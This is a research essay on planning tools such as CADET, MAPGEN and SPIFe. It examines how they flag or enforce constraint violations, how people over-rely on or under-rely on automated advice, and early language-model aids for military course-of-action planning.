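Hayes and colleagues studied a similar problem with 18 military subjects, nine from the Army and nine from the Air Force. They classed five as experts, with at least six years of service, and 13 as intermediates. Each subject listed possible enemy courses of action in three scenarios. In one of the three procedures, the subject saw Weasel's list first. In the other two, the subject made a list by hand and then either chose between that list and Weasel's or revised their own. Two evaluators with Army expertise scored the results from 1 to 10, and their scores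 agreed closely.

Weasel improved the lists overall (p = 0.018). The intermediates improved significantly, nearly reaching the experts' level, while the experts' scores did not change significantly. This is good evidence that a planning aid can make up for a lack of experience, at least when the aid works well.

In the third scenario, Weasel's list left out every plan in which the enemy covered all the approaches. The subjects' average score still did not fall, but some subjects repeated the omission (the paper gives the number as three in one place and five in others). Only one subject had made the same omission when working by hand.

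If the larger number is correct, the five included three of the study's five experts and two of its 13 intermediates. Four of the five had made their own lists before they saw Weasel's. Since only one person had made the mistake by hand, at least three must have listed the enemy plans that Weasel had missed and then dropped them.

Making their own lists first did not protect these subjects. The four-to-one split does not show that doing so hurt them, because two of the three procedures began with the subject's own list. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation like the flight program's eastern route. CADET's output was closer to a single recommendation, because each run produced one plan.

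Neither experiment tested flags like CADET's violation marks, which direct the officer's attention to a particular place. Nothing on the screen marked the eastern route as unsafe or Weasel's list as incomplete. The studies therefore apply most directly to faults that CADET did not mark, such as return fire that is missing because no guns are in range. Kahn and colleagues describe errors of omission, in which people fail to act because an automated system gave no alert. An officer who carefully resolves 12 marked violations may still miss an unmarked fault.

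### When people follow or reject AI advice

Researchers now usually distinguish over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which it defines as rejecting correct advice. Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who rejects 40% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones will change 8 wrong answers to right and 8 right answers to wrong, and so will still end up with 80 correct, the same as the tool alone.

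Training may improve this balance. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identify a military target. The cadets could change their answers after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, but the researchers could not prove that military training was the cause. The cadets were also not yet officers, and deciding whether to accept a late attack, unlike identifying a target, often has no correct answer.

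Experienced crews can also reject a system's correct output, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the pilots who accepted the eastern route. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

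The best evidence for the CADET designers' view comes from courts. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on judges, reports that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm that advised them. When researchers gave a prediction model additional information that was available to the judges, it predicted the successful judges' decisions better but the unsuccessful judges' decisions worse. The successful judges may therefore have been better at picking out the details that mattered, though the sample had only 62 judges. Other overrides looked much less like expertise. In sentencing, a convict's race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and Black convicts received longer sentences.

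People also tend to mix their own judgement with a program's when they should choose between them. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when their insight was less valuable. Suppose a tool allows 60 minutes for refuelling, but an officer knows that one of the two pumps is broken and that the job will take 120. If the officer compromises and plans for 90, the unit will leave half an hour late. If both pumps were working and the officer were just pessimistic, the same compromise would waste half an hour.

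Explanations do not reliably fix this. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with help from an AI model. Showing them an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence helped users follow good advice and question bad advice, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

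People may be less likely to catch errors when a tool is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding is a reason for caution about the CADET users who stopped inspecting the plan in stages once they trusted the tool.

### When an override adds information

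An officer's override is most likely to improve a plan when it rests on a specific, recent fact that the tool does not have and that affects the violated constraint, such as "The enemy company left the road at dawn." Another officer can check that fact. "These timings are always too pessimistic" is a claim about the tool's rules, and the staff should test it against records of earlier operations. Asking the drone planners how long each aircraft spent on the ground would probably have revealed their error.

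Overrides are more likely to add errors when the question depends on adding up times or supplies across a long plan. They are also risky when an officer rejects one alternative because of a single fault and accepts the tool's plan by default. Layton and colleagues proposed that the program show the best route on each side of a storm so that pilots would have to compare them, but warned that people might then focus on the displayed routes and overlook a better one.

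A commander who accepts a greater risk to achieve the objective overrides the tool in a different way. The tool's calculation may be correct, and no additional data would show that the commander had chosen wrongly. The tool can still inform that choice by showing the likely losses.

An officer who overrides a plan because of a fact the tool lacks can check that decision by entering the fact and running the plan again, which is practical with a tool as fast as CADET. If the enemy company has left, the poor force ratio should disappear, but the new plan may also show the battalion arriving an hour early, before its support is in place.

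## How violations are displayed and what the trials of CADET showed

CADET's developers argued that officers fix violations best when they can see the whole plan. To do this, officers must be able to read a plan of several hundred tasks and find the conflicts in it. Experienced officers saw CADET's plans in two trials, and in one trial they had trouble reading them.

### What the officer saw

CADET's main display was a large synchronization matrix that showed the recommended tasks, the enemy's expected actions and the state of each unit's supplies. An officer could click on a cell to see which unit was doing the task and where, and browse to related items. CADET could also animate the units' movements on a map. Kott and colleagues built little else for the interface because they expected the Army to put CADET inside a larger system with its own screens.

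The clearest published example of a warning is the supply display. One version graphs a single unit's stocks and losses over the course of the plan. Another lists all the units in a table and colours cells red and black where ammunition runs short, as it does for unit 1-43. The table suits supply problems because a shortage belongs to one unit, and a reader can see it coming by following that unit's row.

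A time violation involves two tasks. Suppose a seizure is in the main-effort row, and the attack that depends on it is in another row, several columns away. Colouring one cell does not show which task it conflicts with, or by how many minutes. Colouring is just as limited for a poor force ratio, which depends on a friendly unit in one row and an enemy unit in another. Kott and colleagues write that CADET displayed its plans "with infeasibilities highlighted", but do not say whether the display linked a highlighted task to the one it conflicted with.

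An animated map lets a viewer see two columns of vehicles heading for the same bridge, which is hard to spot in a table. But the map shows one moment at a time, so the viewer has to remember when the seizure ended to notice that the attack started too early.

### Why officers struggled with a familiar format

Rasch and colleagues found that officers in the Fort Leavenworth trial had difficulty understanding CADET's matrices, even though all of them had served for at least 11 years and the matrices followed the conventional layout. The researchers suggest that a matrix may work only as shorthand for one's own thinking. The officers who wrote "Accept risk with no TCF" in the Dagger plan presumably remembered which reserves they had considered and what they expected the enemy to do in the rear area. A reader who was not involved in the planning has only those five words. CADET's users were always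 in that reader's position, because the program had worked out the details without them.

The size of the plans made the problem worse. The published part of the Dagger matrix has 11 time columns and many empty cells, but a CADET plan could contain up to 500 actions.

The right remedy depends on whether officers struggle with the matrix because of its size or because they lack context. If size is the main problem, the program could hide routine tasks. If readers are missing the reasoning, hiding tasks would leave them with even less of it, and the program should show why each task is in the plan. Researchers could test this by giving officers a handwritten matrix of ordinary size from another staff. If the officers struggled with that too, size would not be the main cause. Neither trial included such a test, and Kott and colleagues offer the shorthand theory only as a possible explanation.

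Rasch and colleagues concluded that a system like theirs needed animation to present the plan, although they list an animated map among CADET's possible outputs. They do not report whether the officers used the map. Kott and colleagues later doubted that either maps or matrices were the most promising approach.

The finding weakens the developers' case for letting people resolve violations. CADET showed the whole plan on screen, but an officer who could not follow it could not easily judge what a violation meant for the rest of the operation.

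### The trial at Fort Leavenworth

The Army's battle laboratory ran the trial over three days in fiscal year 2000. CADET was part of a suite called ICCES, the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part. They spent four hours of the first day learning the system in pairs. The researchers then divided them into two groups of four with roughly equal tactical and technical skills.

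On the second day, both groups received the same briefing from a simulated higher headquarters. One group planned by hand and the other used ICCES. Each had to produce three sketches and statements, and a matrix for the option it considered best. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and planned for a slightly different scenario.

The laboratory mainly wanted to know whether such tools would make planning mechanical and easy for an enemy to predict. Rasch and colleagues saw no sign of this, and they attributed that to the officers' freedom to draw whatever concept they liked. The plans from both methods had roughly the same estimated friendly losses and mission completion times.

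The officers edited 10–15% of the matrix entries, and Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with the rest. But the officers also had trouble understanding the matrix, so they may have missed faults in the entries they left alone. The edit rate does not show how many of those entries they had checked.

Rasch and colleagues also estimated that ICCES could shorten the analysis of a course of action by several hours once the sketch was in the system. Drawing the sketch on a computer might take as long as drawing it by hand.

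The researchers declined to claim statistical relevance for any of their results. There were only four planning sessions, two with each method, and they could not fully account for differences in personality. The swap also complicated the comparison, because by the third day both groups had practised working together, and the group using ICCES for the first time had to remember training from two days earlier.

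Kott and colleagues later described what appears to be the same trial, but they reported two teams of eight officers, one for each method, and did not mention a swap. The earlier report is much more detailed, so its total of eight officers is probably correct.

### The blind grading

For the other trial, Kott and colleagues collected five brigade-sized attack scenarios from past Army exercises, along with the sketches and handwritten matrices the staffs had produced. They ran CADET on all five. A retired Army officer then reviewed its plans and changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries in each.

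In a few cases the original statement was missing, and the researchers reconstructed it from the sketch and the staff's finished matrix, so CADET may have received hints of the human solution.

To prevent bias for or against computers, the researchers put all the matrices into spreadsheets and made two versions of each. One kept the original style. For the other, they tidied the human plans to look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's plans to make them look human. This produced 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

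Nine judges, all Army or Marine officers ranked major or above, each graded four packages without knowing how they were made. No judge saw the same scenario twice. Each package received three grades from 1 to 10: one for correctness and feasibility, one for completeness and thoroughness, and one for how the plan compared with those the judge usually saw. A 5 meant typical quality.

CADET's plans scored an average of 4.2 and the human staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Both averages are slightly below what the judges considered typical. Ground and colleagues add that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one.

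Kott and colleagues correctly call the difference statistically insignificant, but the trial was too small to show that the plans were equally good. Nine judges assessed four packages each, which gave 36 assessments, about 18 of human plans and 18 of CADET's. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from an advantage of about 1.5 points for the human plans to one of about 1.1 points for CADET's.

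The style of the matrix may have mattered more than who made the plan. Kott and colleagues give the averages for the undisguised plans, and the averages for the disguised ones can be estimated from the overall figures.

| Who made the plan | Style the judges saw | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Human (original) | 3.9 |
| Human staff | Machine (disguised) | about 5.0 |
| CADET and its editor | Machine (original) | 4.4 |
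| CADET and its editor | Human (disguised) | about 4.0 |

The same human plans scored about a point higher after someone tidied them up, and CADET's plans scored almost half a point lower after someone added mistakes. Each row has so few grades that these differences could be due to chance, but they are larger than the 0.2-point difference between CADET and the human staffs.

Some judges strongly disliked the size and detail of CADET's matrices, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted their time on them. Kott and colleagues suggest the program could get better grades by automatically showing less detail. In a flagged plan, that could hide tasks an officer needs to see to understand a violation.

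The grades also reflect how a plan looks to an experienced reader, which can differ from how well it would work. According to Kott and Ownby, the judges never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, although the program did not look ahead. Testing the plans in a simulated battle would have been a harder test.

### How much time CADET saved

Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, with less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review and editing. The human plans took about 16 person-hours each, or 40 times as long. Kott and colleagues describe this difference as almost two orders of magnitude, although two orders of magnitude would be a factor of 100.

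Both figures are partly estimates. The researchers had no records of how long the original staffs had worked, so people who had seen similar exercises estimated that the work took four or five officers three or four hours. This gives 12 to 20 person-hours, and a factor of 30 to 50.

They also left out the time needed to enter the sketch and statement into CADET, because they expected future headquarters to receive these electronically. If entering them took half an hour, the total would rise to 0.9 person-hours and the factor would fall to about 18, but CADET would still have saved most of the work.

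Some of the saved time might be lost later, though, if other people's matrices are hard to read and the rest of the staff need time to learn the plan. Four officers who have argued over a plan for four hours know it well, but only one person had worked with CADET's version, for 20 minutes.

### What neither trial compared

Both trials compared officers who had CADET with officers who did not. The results are therefore evidence about whether CADET was useful, but not about whether it should have backtracked. A version with backtracking might have scored the same 4.2, or much higher or lower.

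The published results also contain no count of violations. If CADET found few violations in the five graded scenarios, the trial hardly tested its way of handling them. The retired officer's light editing could mean that there were few violations or that he left many in place. The judges presumably saw no violation marks, since these would have revealed which plans came from a machine.

The researchers also did not measure how good the officers' fixes were. An edit might have removed a violation, moved it to another unit, or been unrelated to any violation. The judges' grade for correctness and feasibility is the closest measure, but the reported averages combine it with the other grades.

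More recent evidence supports part of the developers' reasoning. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that help people plan trips. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may accept a lower rating if the meals cost less than half as much, but may not realise this until they see the options. The researchers let agents either ask about preferences or show plans that broke the stated request, with the same limit on how often the user would respond. They measured how well each agent's revised request matched the plans the user would accept, on a scale from 0 to 100.

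Showing plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking with one AI model and 11.2 points higher with another. These gains are large, since the best of 14 ready-made agent systems scored only 14 on the same scale. The users were simulated, but when 20 people judged a sample of the choices, the majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other.

This fits the developers' view that people discover which limits they would relax when they see a concrete plan. But the travellers could still carry out plans that broke their preferences. The same is true of a plan that falls below the planning minimum for the force ratio, but not of one that gives a battalion two jobs at nine o'clock. Zhang and colleagues did not compare search methods for conflicts that make a plan impossible to carry out.

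### An experiment that would test the design

A direct test would need three versions of one tool, with the same rules and display. A flag-only version would flag violations without backtracking, as CADET did. A search-then-flag version would look for a plan without violations and flag only those it could not remove. A strict version would backtrack and show a plan only if it met every constraint, which is the design CADET's developers rejected.

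Officers would use these versions on outlines into which the researchers had built particular problems:

| Problem built into the outline | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A double-booked battery, with another one free | Whether officers find a repair that a search would find |
| A neighbouring brigade has offered a battery, but only the officer's briefing mentions it | Whether officers use facts the program lacks |
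| A search can avoid a ten-minute delay only by taking guns from the main attack | Whether officers notice a bad trade that has no flag |
| A faulty rule doubles the refuelling time | Whether officers recognise a false flag |
| No friendly guns can reach an enemy battery, and the tool marks nothing | Whether flags draw attention away from other faults |

The study of Weasel, the tool that lists possible enemy plans, is a model for the procedure. Hayes and colleagues had every subject work on every scenario and use every method, varying the order so that practice would not favour one method. The correlation between their two evaluators' scores was at least 0.90 in each scenario, whereas CADET's judges often disagreed about the same plan.

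Researchers could test false flags more closely by adapting Kahn and colleagues' experiment with West Point cadets, which varied whether the advice was correct and whether it came with high or low confidence. Like the cadets, officers could give their judgement before and after a flag appeared, which would show whether the flag had improved their judgement or only changed it.

The researchers should mainly record whether the officer removed, accepted or missed each violation, how long this took, and whether the change broke anything else. They could then run the finished plans in a simulation that included the facts missing from the tool. Before any of this, they should check that officers can read the display, for example by asking them to find every task that depends on a marked one. If most cannot, the three versions might produce equally poor results for reasons unrelated to search.

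Such an experiment would have to be larger than the blind grading. If the grades again had a standard deviation of 2, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two versions would require about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 63

assessments of each version, compared with about 18 per side in the CADET trial. Detecting half a point would take about 250. Having each officer use all three versions would reduce these numbers, because differences between officers would matter less.

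Finding that many officers would be difficult. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes the same problem in a study of another planning tool. The tool's designers recruited members of the public online and gave them artificial preferences worth a set number of points. This makes success easy to score, but members of the public lack the experience that CADET's developers were counting on. Cadets would be a reasonable compromise. The researchers could give each cadet a page of facts that the tool lacked, such as the offer of a battery, though this would not reproduce 15 years of service.

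If Kott and colleagues were right that backtracking is largely useless, officers using the flag-only version should produce plans at least as good as those of officers using search-then-flag, and should more often protect the guns for the main attack. If officers regularly overlooked the free battery, the program should have searched before asking them. The strict version would probably do worst when the solution was to use the neighbour's battery, because the officers would have no plan to fit it into.

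## NASA's Mars planning tools: from enforced constraints to flagged violations

CADET's trials never compared flagging with backtracking, but NASA has used versions of both designs for the same kind of work. From 2004, planners for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity used MAPGEN, which searched with backtracking and kept every plan consistent with its constraints. SPIFe, the toolkit that followed, lets people build plans that break constraints but marks the violations. Some of the developers worked on both tools and explained in print why they changed the design.

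### A new plan every Martian day

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who built the tool, describes planning a Mars rover's activities to a hard deadline. During the main mission, the team on Earth had 19.5 hours of each Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, to study the latest data, decide what the rover should do next and prepare the commands. Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than would fit, so that the rover's time and energy would not go to waste.

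A planner then combined these requests into a schedule that stayed within the limits on power and other resources and obeyed the flight rules, which are the mission's safety rules. A flight rule might, for example, forbid the rover from moving its arm while driving. The planner presented the schedule at an approval meeting, where scientists and engineers criticised it and decided whether to accept it.

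MAPGEN's interface came from an older NASA editor, APGEN, which could calculate resource use and point out broken rules but could not help fix them. MAPGEN's builders added enforcement by connecting APGEN to EUROPA, a planning program that narrows time windows much as CADET did but can also backtrack.

### How MAPGEN kept the plan consistent

MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and left the activity out of the plan if it reached the limit before finding a place for it. Planners needed an answer quickly, so the builders accepted that the search would sometimes miss a solution. A rejected activity, like a flagged task in CADET, might have fitted if the program had made different choices. But MAPGEN dropped the activity to keep the plan within its constraints, whereas CADET left the task in and let the plan violate a constraint. Dropping activities suited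 the rover teams because the scientists had requested more than the plan could hold and some requests had to go anyway.

MAPGEN also enforced time constraints while people edited the plan. Suppose two measurements of the atmosphere must start at least 30 minutes apart, and the plan has them at 10:00 and 10:30. If the planner drags the first to 10:20, MAPGEN moves the second to 10:50. If the second must start by 11:00, the first can start no later than 10:30, so MAPGEN doesn't let the planner drag it later than that. The builders called this a constrained move.

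This feature worked only for plans without violations, because EUROPA could not otherwise use the time windows of linked activities to calculate how far an activity could move. Allowing even one conflict would have required a different way to calculate these limits.

Some of those limits came from the program's own choices. If the rover had to drive and use its arm, either could come first, but MAPGEN had to pick an order. If it put the arm work first, dragging that work later pushed the drive later too. A planner who wanted the drive first could use a "super-move", which suspended such ordering choices until the activity was in its new place. It did not suspend the scientists' constraints or the flight rules.

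### Why planners avoided the "plan all" button

MAPGEN had a "plan all" function that could build the whole plan automatically. Planners rarely used it, even though its plans contained close to the largest possible number of observations. In a NASA presentation, *The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning*, Smith (2013) also reports that planners seldom used automated planning, but he credits MAPGEN with significantly improving the science the rovers returned.

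According to Bresina and colleagues, the automatic plans tended to have no intuitive structure, so planners struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. The plans also did not reflect preferences missing from the model. For example, scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be taken between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not specify that they wanted them as far apart as possible.

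Planners preferred to select a few requests, have MAPGEN fit them in, look at the result and then add a few more. This produced much the same plan as "plan all", but they understood it because they had seen it built step by step. They also had a complete, valid plan ready at almost any moment.

CADET's users, by contrast, came to prefer having the program expand the whole plan at once. The difference may arise because rover planners had to defend their plans to specialists at an approval meeting within hours. Kott and colleagues do not describe a similar requirement for CADET's users.

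The unpopularity of "plan all" is therefore weak evidence against backtracking. Planners kept using MAPGEN's search, but in small portions. They avoided finished plans that they had not helped to build, and a program that never backtracks can produce such plans just as easily.

### Conflicts too long to read

The clearest lesson for MAPGEN's builders was that the program needed to explain its failures better. When it could not insert an activity, it could display a minimal conflict set. Planners found these sets useful when they edited the scientists' constraints. But when planners were building a plan, the sets could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used them, to find bugs.

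The sets grew so long because MAPGEN began enforcing an activity's constraints only when the planner tried to insert that activity. By then, the program had already ordered other activities to satisfy the old constraints. The chain connecting a new constraint to an old ordering choice could run through much of the plan, including the small steps that make up each activity.

Bresina and colleagues later worked on ways to shorten the sets. They replaced the small steps inside an activity with its total duration, then merged runs of durations and known time constraints into single items. On examples from the rover mission, this typically made a set about ten times shorter. A set of 300 constraints would still have about 30 items, which is a lot to read before a deadline. They also proposed reporting only the activities at the ends of a chain. The planner could expand any item that was unclear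 in its short form.

Planners also sometimes wanted to work "temporarily" with plans that broke rules. Suppose a planner wants to swap two observations that each fill the only slot available to the other. Moving one creates an overlap, which disappears once the other moves. A tool that forbids every overlap blocks this step, so the planner has to remove one observation and put it back later. The builders designed a way to switch rules off and on again, but never had the chance to implement it in MAPGEN.

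### SPIFe: the planner as adviser

During the rovers' main mission, specialists in human-computer interaction spent 90 days studying how the operations teams worked. Their findings influenced the planning tool SPIFe. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes SPIFe and explains the change from enforcing constraints to flagging violations.

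Planners found it disconcerting when activities jumped around the timeline for no apparent reason, even if the jump fixed a violation. The desired plan could also conflict with the model when the teams agreed on an exception to an operating rule or discovered that the model was wrong, as sometimes happened. They had no time to correct the model before the commands had to go out. A faulty rule blocks a workable plan if the tool enforces it, but only produces a needless warning if the tool just flags violations.

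SPIFe checks the plan after each edit and lists the violations in a panel called the Plan Advisor. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy (2011), in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, add that coloured or otherwise distinct borders can mark the activities responsible for a violation. This helps most with time conflicts, which involve two activities.

For simple conflicts, the planner can choose from a menu of common fixes. For harder ones, a "Fix Violations" command has EUROPA calculate new times. EUROPA may also remove an activity from the schedule if it cannot repair the violation otherwise. The screen highlights each activity EUROPA moves and shows the change, and the planner can undo the changes.

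SPIFe therefore kept the search but made it optional. A CADET user had to work out alone how to fix a double-booked battery, but a SPIFe user can ask the program to look for a repair and reject the result if it sacrifices something important.

Strict enforcement also remained an option. In *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support*, Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues describe a mode that prevents any edit that would create a violation, much like MAPGEN's constrained move. They suggest this mode could help when people have to change a plan unexpectedly during an operation. In the normal mode, users can suspend constraints and keep working.

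The Phoenix Mars lander was the first mission with its own version of SPIFe. After the landing in May 2008, a planner added an observation for the robotic-arm team, positioned it and checked its effect on resources within seconds, according to NASA's *Ensemble Planning Tool Used by Phoenix Science Team*. NASA also chose SPIFe for its next large rover, the Mars Science Laboratory, and adapted it for planning on the International Space Station.

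The developers' decision to loosen the tool is informative because they had seen people use a strict one every day. But they published no comparison of planning time or plan quality. SPIFe also had a new interface, a faster version of EUROPA and closer links to the other mission software, so any improvement could have come from those changes. The stricter approach had not failed either, since the rover teams had produced nearly 2,000 plans with MAPGEN and its companion tools by 2006.

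### Experiments with people who schedule their own work

Researchers have run controlled experiments on a related problem. Astronauts far from Earth will have to change their own schedules because messages to mission control will take too long. NASA's Playbook software lets them drag activities along a timeline and automatically checks constraints, such as whether two people are scheduled to use the same treadmill at the same time.

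In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (Marquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2023), 15 people without scheduling expertise solved a set of problems in a laboratory. Both the number and the type of constraints affected their efficiency, effectiveness and perceived workload.

The researchers then tested two aids. "No-Go zones" shade the parts of the timeline where an activity would break a constraint, so the user sees the problem before making the move. "Suggested fixes" show the user a way to remove a violation after it appears. The tests took place in HERA, a mock spacecraft in Houston where crews of four spend 45 days on a simulated mission.

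*Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025) reports on 16 crew members from four missions. Each person had to schedule one working day for the whole crew. Two of the four crews had the aids. Participants with the aids finished 20% faster and committed 33% fewer violations, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The next campaign added four crews, reversed the order so that the first two crews had the aids, and gave each person two days to schedule. Shelat, Homer and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions*, combined the questionnaires from all 32 people. The table shows four of their seven measures.

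| Measure | With aids | Without aids | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usability (0 to 100) | 88.4 | 81.6 | 0.090 |
| Efficiency (−3 to +3) | 2.28 | 1.78 | 0.033 |
| Dependability (−3 to +3) | 2.34 | 1.73 | 0.018 |
| Ease of learning (−3 to +3) | 2.38 | 2.20 | 0.405 |

Dependability here means whether users feel in control of the tool. People who could see the limits in advance apparently felt more in control, even though the shading discouraged some of their choices. However, neither significant result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven measures, which requires *p* below about 0.007 (0.05 ÷ 7). Crew members also lived and planned together, so their answers were not fully independent, and the study in effect compared four crews with four others.

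These experiments tested whether extra help improves a tool that permits violations. No group used software that blocked violations, so the experiments cannot show whether flagging is better than enforcement. Adding such a group would be fairly simple because Playbook already calculates where an activity can go. The researchers could have one version stop users at the edge of a No-Go zone and another let them cross it.

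Preliminary results in *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) suggest how people would use the freedom to reschedule. Crews in the first of two campaigns rescheduled about one in four of the activities they were allowed to move. About half of these changes shifted the start by 30 minutes or less, and about a sixth by five minutes or less. Someone who can see that a task is running late has information the original schedule lacked, and many of the changes moved an activity to the present or postponed one that was due.

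### A violation in a draft and a violation in an order

A planner may leave a violation in a draft and come back to it later, or a commander may decide to carry out a plan that still contains one. NASA's experience mainly supports allowing the first. Tech Briefs, describing SPIFe in 2015, states that the finished plan is free of constraint and flight-rule violations and that a mission-approved tool has verified it. Planners could therefore leave violations in the plan while they worked on it, but had to remove them before the commands were sent to Mars.

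Marquez likewise considers a violation-free plan "essential" for astronauts who schedule their own work. The absence of violations shows that the plan is feasible and helps the astronauts react in an emergency. If a pump fails while the schedule still contains a conflict, the crew has to deal with both at once.

In practice, a finished plan could still break a stored rule. SPIFe's developers wrote in 2011 that users considered violations acceptable "in many cases". The user could then waive the violation and enter a reason, which SPIFe saved with the plan. Waived violations presumably count as resolved in the Tech Briefs account.

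But according to Aghevli and colleagues, the usual reason for waiving a violation was an error or omission in the model or the constraints. Suppose a rule requires 25 minutes of heating before the rover uses a camera, but the engineers know that 15 is enough. A plan with 15 minutes violates the rule without putting the camera at extra risk, and the waiver corrects the model for a day. Less often, the team made a one-time exception. This is closer to a military decision, because the rule may be sound and the team still chose not to follow it.

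A commander may knowingly attack at 2:1 because the objective is worth the losses, and no correction to the model would remove that violation. If a plan gives a unit two jobs at nine o'clock, a commander who accepts the conflict is deciding, perhaps without noticing, that one job will be late or will not happen.

Rover teams also had less need than commanders to accept real violations. If an observation did not fit, they could often drop it and try again another day, whereas a commander who drops a supporting attack may have to give up the main one. Rover teams could also allow for uncertainty with generous margins. Smith describes planning as if the rover and the obstacles were bigger than they are, activities took longer and the battery held less. Such margins mean the rover does some less science, whereas adding half an hour to every movement in a battle gives the enemy half an hour to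 respond.

When time ran out, a MAPGEN planner had a smaller plan that the team could still send, while a SPIFe planner with unresolved violations still had work to do. Because the enemy will not wait, a brigade staff interrupted halfway through its repairs may have to issue the flawed plan.

CADET's designers wanted its flags to help with both drafting and deciding, but the published descriptions don't include a way to mark a violation as accepted. An officer taking over a shift who found a battery marked as over-committed would have to ask whether the previous officer had accepted the conflict or had not fixed it yet.

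## Planning aids built on learned models: refusing, flagging or missing an infeasible plan

CADET, MAPGEN and SPIFe stored each constraint, such as a minimum gap between two tasks, as a separate item that a program could check. A language model may not store constraints this way. Stating a limit in its instructions makes plans that break the limit less likely but does not rule them out. The model can therefore return a well-written but infeasible plan with no flag, because no step compared the plan with the limit.

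A trained policy, a program that has learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation, has a similar weakness. Training that never penalises a violation does not teach the policy to avoid it.

### Plans that read well

*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes an early military example from the US Army's research laboratory. The program gave a language model excerpts from doctrine along with the commander's mission, as text and images. The model produced courses of action within seconds and revised them in response to the commander's comments. Goecks tested the program in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, against a human expert and other learning programs.

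CADET's users also reviewed a plan, asked for changes and quickly received a new version. But CADET recalculated times and supplies on each run and highlighted the conflicts it found. If a language model revises a plan only in response to comments, a fault that the commander does not notice can remain in every version.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that during a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, one team asked Donovan, a tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for an initial plan. The plan did not account for resource limits, but it looked valid and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that they lacked the resources for it. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team almost lost the game because of the delay.

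Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might well have kept within the limits. The player's remark still matters because Donovan had given no sign that the plan was infeasible, and the player took this as approval. In CADET, by contrast, an unmarked task had at least passed some checks.

*From Strategy to Code*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes a similar problem in a pilot project where AI played a complete wargame without people. The game was coherent as a story but contained critical procedural failures.

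Language models can also find violations that people miss. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), an account by participants, describes a November 2025 exercise in which 32 officers wargamed a Pacific campaign. They entered their units' tasks in a synchronization matrix, and a language model estimated the results, including losses and remaining fuel. In the sixth turn, the model identified a critical fuel shortfall that the supply planners had not noticed at a staging base.

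The officers also had to correct the model, which underestimated the enemy's missile salvos and made some loss estimates that were too optimistic. Such errors hide violations, because a unit that loses fewer aircraft on paper appears able to carry out its next task. The participants do not report how many shortfalls the model missed, so one correct flag is weak evidence of how often an unflagged plan was sound.

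Preparation made a large difference. The instructors gave the model tables of missile hit probabilities, a map grid and a fixed format for each row of the matrix. Earlier versions without these aids lost track of the situation or favoured the friendly side. Even in November, the officers had to restate the situation when the exercise exceeded the amount of text the model could process at once. If a fuel limit drops out of that text, the model may plan without it.

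### Thunderforge and criticism by AI agents

Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, uses language models to criticise plans as well as to help write them. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would also use software from Anduril and Microsoft and would go first to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe.

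Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) describes the Pacific command's plans to use Thunderforge to assess courses of action in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes IEEE Spectrum, several AI agents examine a war plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed. The project was still at an early stage, and its developers planned to connect the agents to internal databases and military simulations.

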